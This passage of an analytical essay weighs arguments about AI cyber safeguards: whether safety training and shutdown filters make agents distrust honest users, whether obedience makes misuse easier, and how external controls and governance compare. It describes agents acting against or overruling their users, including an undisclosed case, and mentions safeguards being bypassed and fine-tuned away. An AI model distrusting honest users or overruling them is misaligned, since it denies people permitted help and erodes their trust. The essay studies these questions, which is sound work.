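The doubling works only if the two companies have similar shares. If attackers used one company's models in 40% of cases and the other's in 10%, the true total would be 50%, but the companies would estimate 80% and 20%. More importantly, the figure leaves out attacks that the safeguards prevented. Suppose there were 100 critical attacks, 60 of them carried out with closed models. The share would be 60% whether the safeguards had stopped 5 other attacks or 900, but removing the safeguards would be far more dangerous in the second case.

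The most informative proposal is to vary safety training and content filters separately. Researchers would compare models with more and less safety training about hacking, and run each with filters ranging from none to very strict. Filters are separate systems that check a model's inputs or outputs, so they don't change its weights. But Campos weakly suspects that they may make agents paranoid, because a filter that stops an agent ends that copy's existence. A filter could have this effect only if the agent knew something about it, for example from its training, so the researchers should also vary what they tell each agent about the filter.

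If misbehaviour increased with more safety training but stayed the same regardless of the filters, developers would have a good reason to rely more on filters. If neither affected misbehaviour, Campos's explanation would probably be wrong.

### The case for keeping safeguards

Campos's current best guess is that society would be better off if developers removed the vast majority of cyber safeguards, including filters that shut agents down, and helped companies adopt AI for defence on a large scale. He argues that sophisticated attackers already get round these safeguards, while law-abiding companies could use more capable and cooperative models to protect themselves. For biological weapons, he would keep the filters but remove the safeguards trained into the model.

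He makes a large concession when he admits that this would give less skilled attackers better access to hacking tools. Safeguards that fail against a state-sponsored group may still stop someone who doesn't know how to disguise a request, and they slow down even skilled attackers. Defenders also have to install their improvements across many organisations, while an attacker can start using a new tool straight away. If developers removed the safeguards before most companies were ready, attackers could benefit first.

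Governments give developers another reason to keep safeguards. According to Techdirt, the Trump administration placed export controls on Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 in June 2026 after someone found a way around their protections, and Anthropic shut down access to both. A company that deliberately removed its protections could expect at least as strong a reaction. This pressure helps explain why developers train so hard against misuse, though the safeguards can still do harm.

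A developer could try Campos's proposal on a small scale without removing protections for everyone. Anthropic already limits Mythos to vetted companies, and Campos mentions it among the models with reduced cyber safeguards. If he is right, vetted security teams should see less misbehaviour from those models than from public versions, provided the models are otherwise similar. Such evidence would justify wider changes much better than one incident does.

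### Obedience and misuse

Campos worries that preventing misuse creates misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that preventing misalignment makes misuse easier, because an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity would let any group it reliably served dominate everyone else.

Methods that make a model more helpful and obedient generally make it more useful for whatever its user or owner wants to do. Training on human feedback teaches a model to follow instructions accurately, which helps someone planning an attack as much as anyone else. Developers add harmlessness training to offset this, but users find ways around it, and people who can fine-tune the model can easily undo it. Steering a model's activations can make it more or less honest. Even openness to correction lets whoever controls the model redirect it.

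An AI system can have goals that match its owner's at one moment, or it can keep following its owner as those goals change. A system that keeps following its owner is easier to misuse, because the owner can direct a plan with many steps and revise it along the way. A system with fixed goals is harder to misuse, but it becomes misaligned if its owner's legitimate aims change and it carries on as before.

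The two arguments differ in more than direction:

| | Campos | Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung |
|---|---|---|
| What developers try to do | Make models resist misuse | Make models pursue the aims people give them |
| The feared side effect | Models distrust and act against honest users | Models become better tools for malicious people |
| Why it would happen | Safety training spreads too widely | Obedience works for bad aims as well as good ones |
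| Systems concerned | Current models | Mainly future AGI |
| Main support | One incident and a proposed mechanism | How alignment techniques work and who could use them |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument has the stronger reasoning, because serious misuse does require an obedient system. But it doesn't show how much any particular technique increases the risk, and they call their conclusion necessarily speculative. Campos makes a more specific claim that researchers could test now. If that claim proved false, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument would be unaffected.

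The same agent might distrust an honest security tester and still obey an attacker with the right disguise. Weakening its safety training might help the tester, but would also make the agent more useful to the attacker.

### Looking for a way out of both

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest aligning a system with everyone's interests instead of one group's, since it would then have no outsiders to harm. Such a system would sometimes have to overrule its user on behalf of other people. Someone could defend Claude's conduct at Keeper as protecting members whom others would reject for their skin tone. Kozloski's anger shows the reaction a developer would face if it built a system to do this, especially if the system didn't disclose it.

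They also recommend research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when people try to manipulate it. Robustness makes misuse harder without making the model more obedient. But Campos blames something similar for the paranoia, so this approach could avoid one trade-off and still face the other. In a footnote, they add that a perfectly robust model could not be redirected, which would be dangerous if its original goals were bad.

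Limiting a model's skills, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2, may avoid both problems. A model that lacks a dangerous skill can't be talked into using it and doesn't need to distrust the people who ask. But honest users lose the same help, and developers can't always separate dangerous skills from useful ones. For example, a model that can find security flaws for someone repairing them can also find them for an attacker.

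Controls outside the model are the most promising option. A company can check who its customers are, monitor what they do and visibly send risky requests to a weaker model. These controls don't make the main model more obedient, and most don't require training it to be suspicious. They do have other drawbacks. In *“Trust Us” Is Not a Control Surface*, a critic objects that Anthropic keeps every prompt and output from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for businesses whose contracts had promised it would keep nothing. Anthropic says the records help it defend against new attacks and reduce false positives. The critic also says Microsoft barred its own employees from the model within a day.

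Controls on customers don't restrain the developer, who can retrain the model or switch the controls off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore put more weight on governance, including slower competition between companies, liability for harm and mandatory risk assessments by outsiders with full access to the systems. They think most such measures would reduce one risk without increasing the other, but they don't claim this for every policy. Publishing a powerful model's weights, for example, would help independent researchers study alignment and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but it would also let anyone remove the safeguards.
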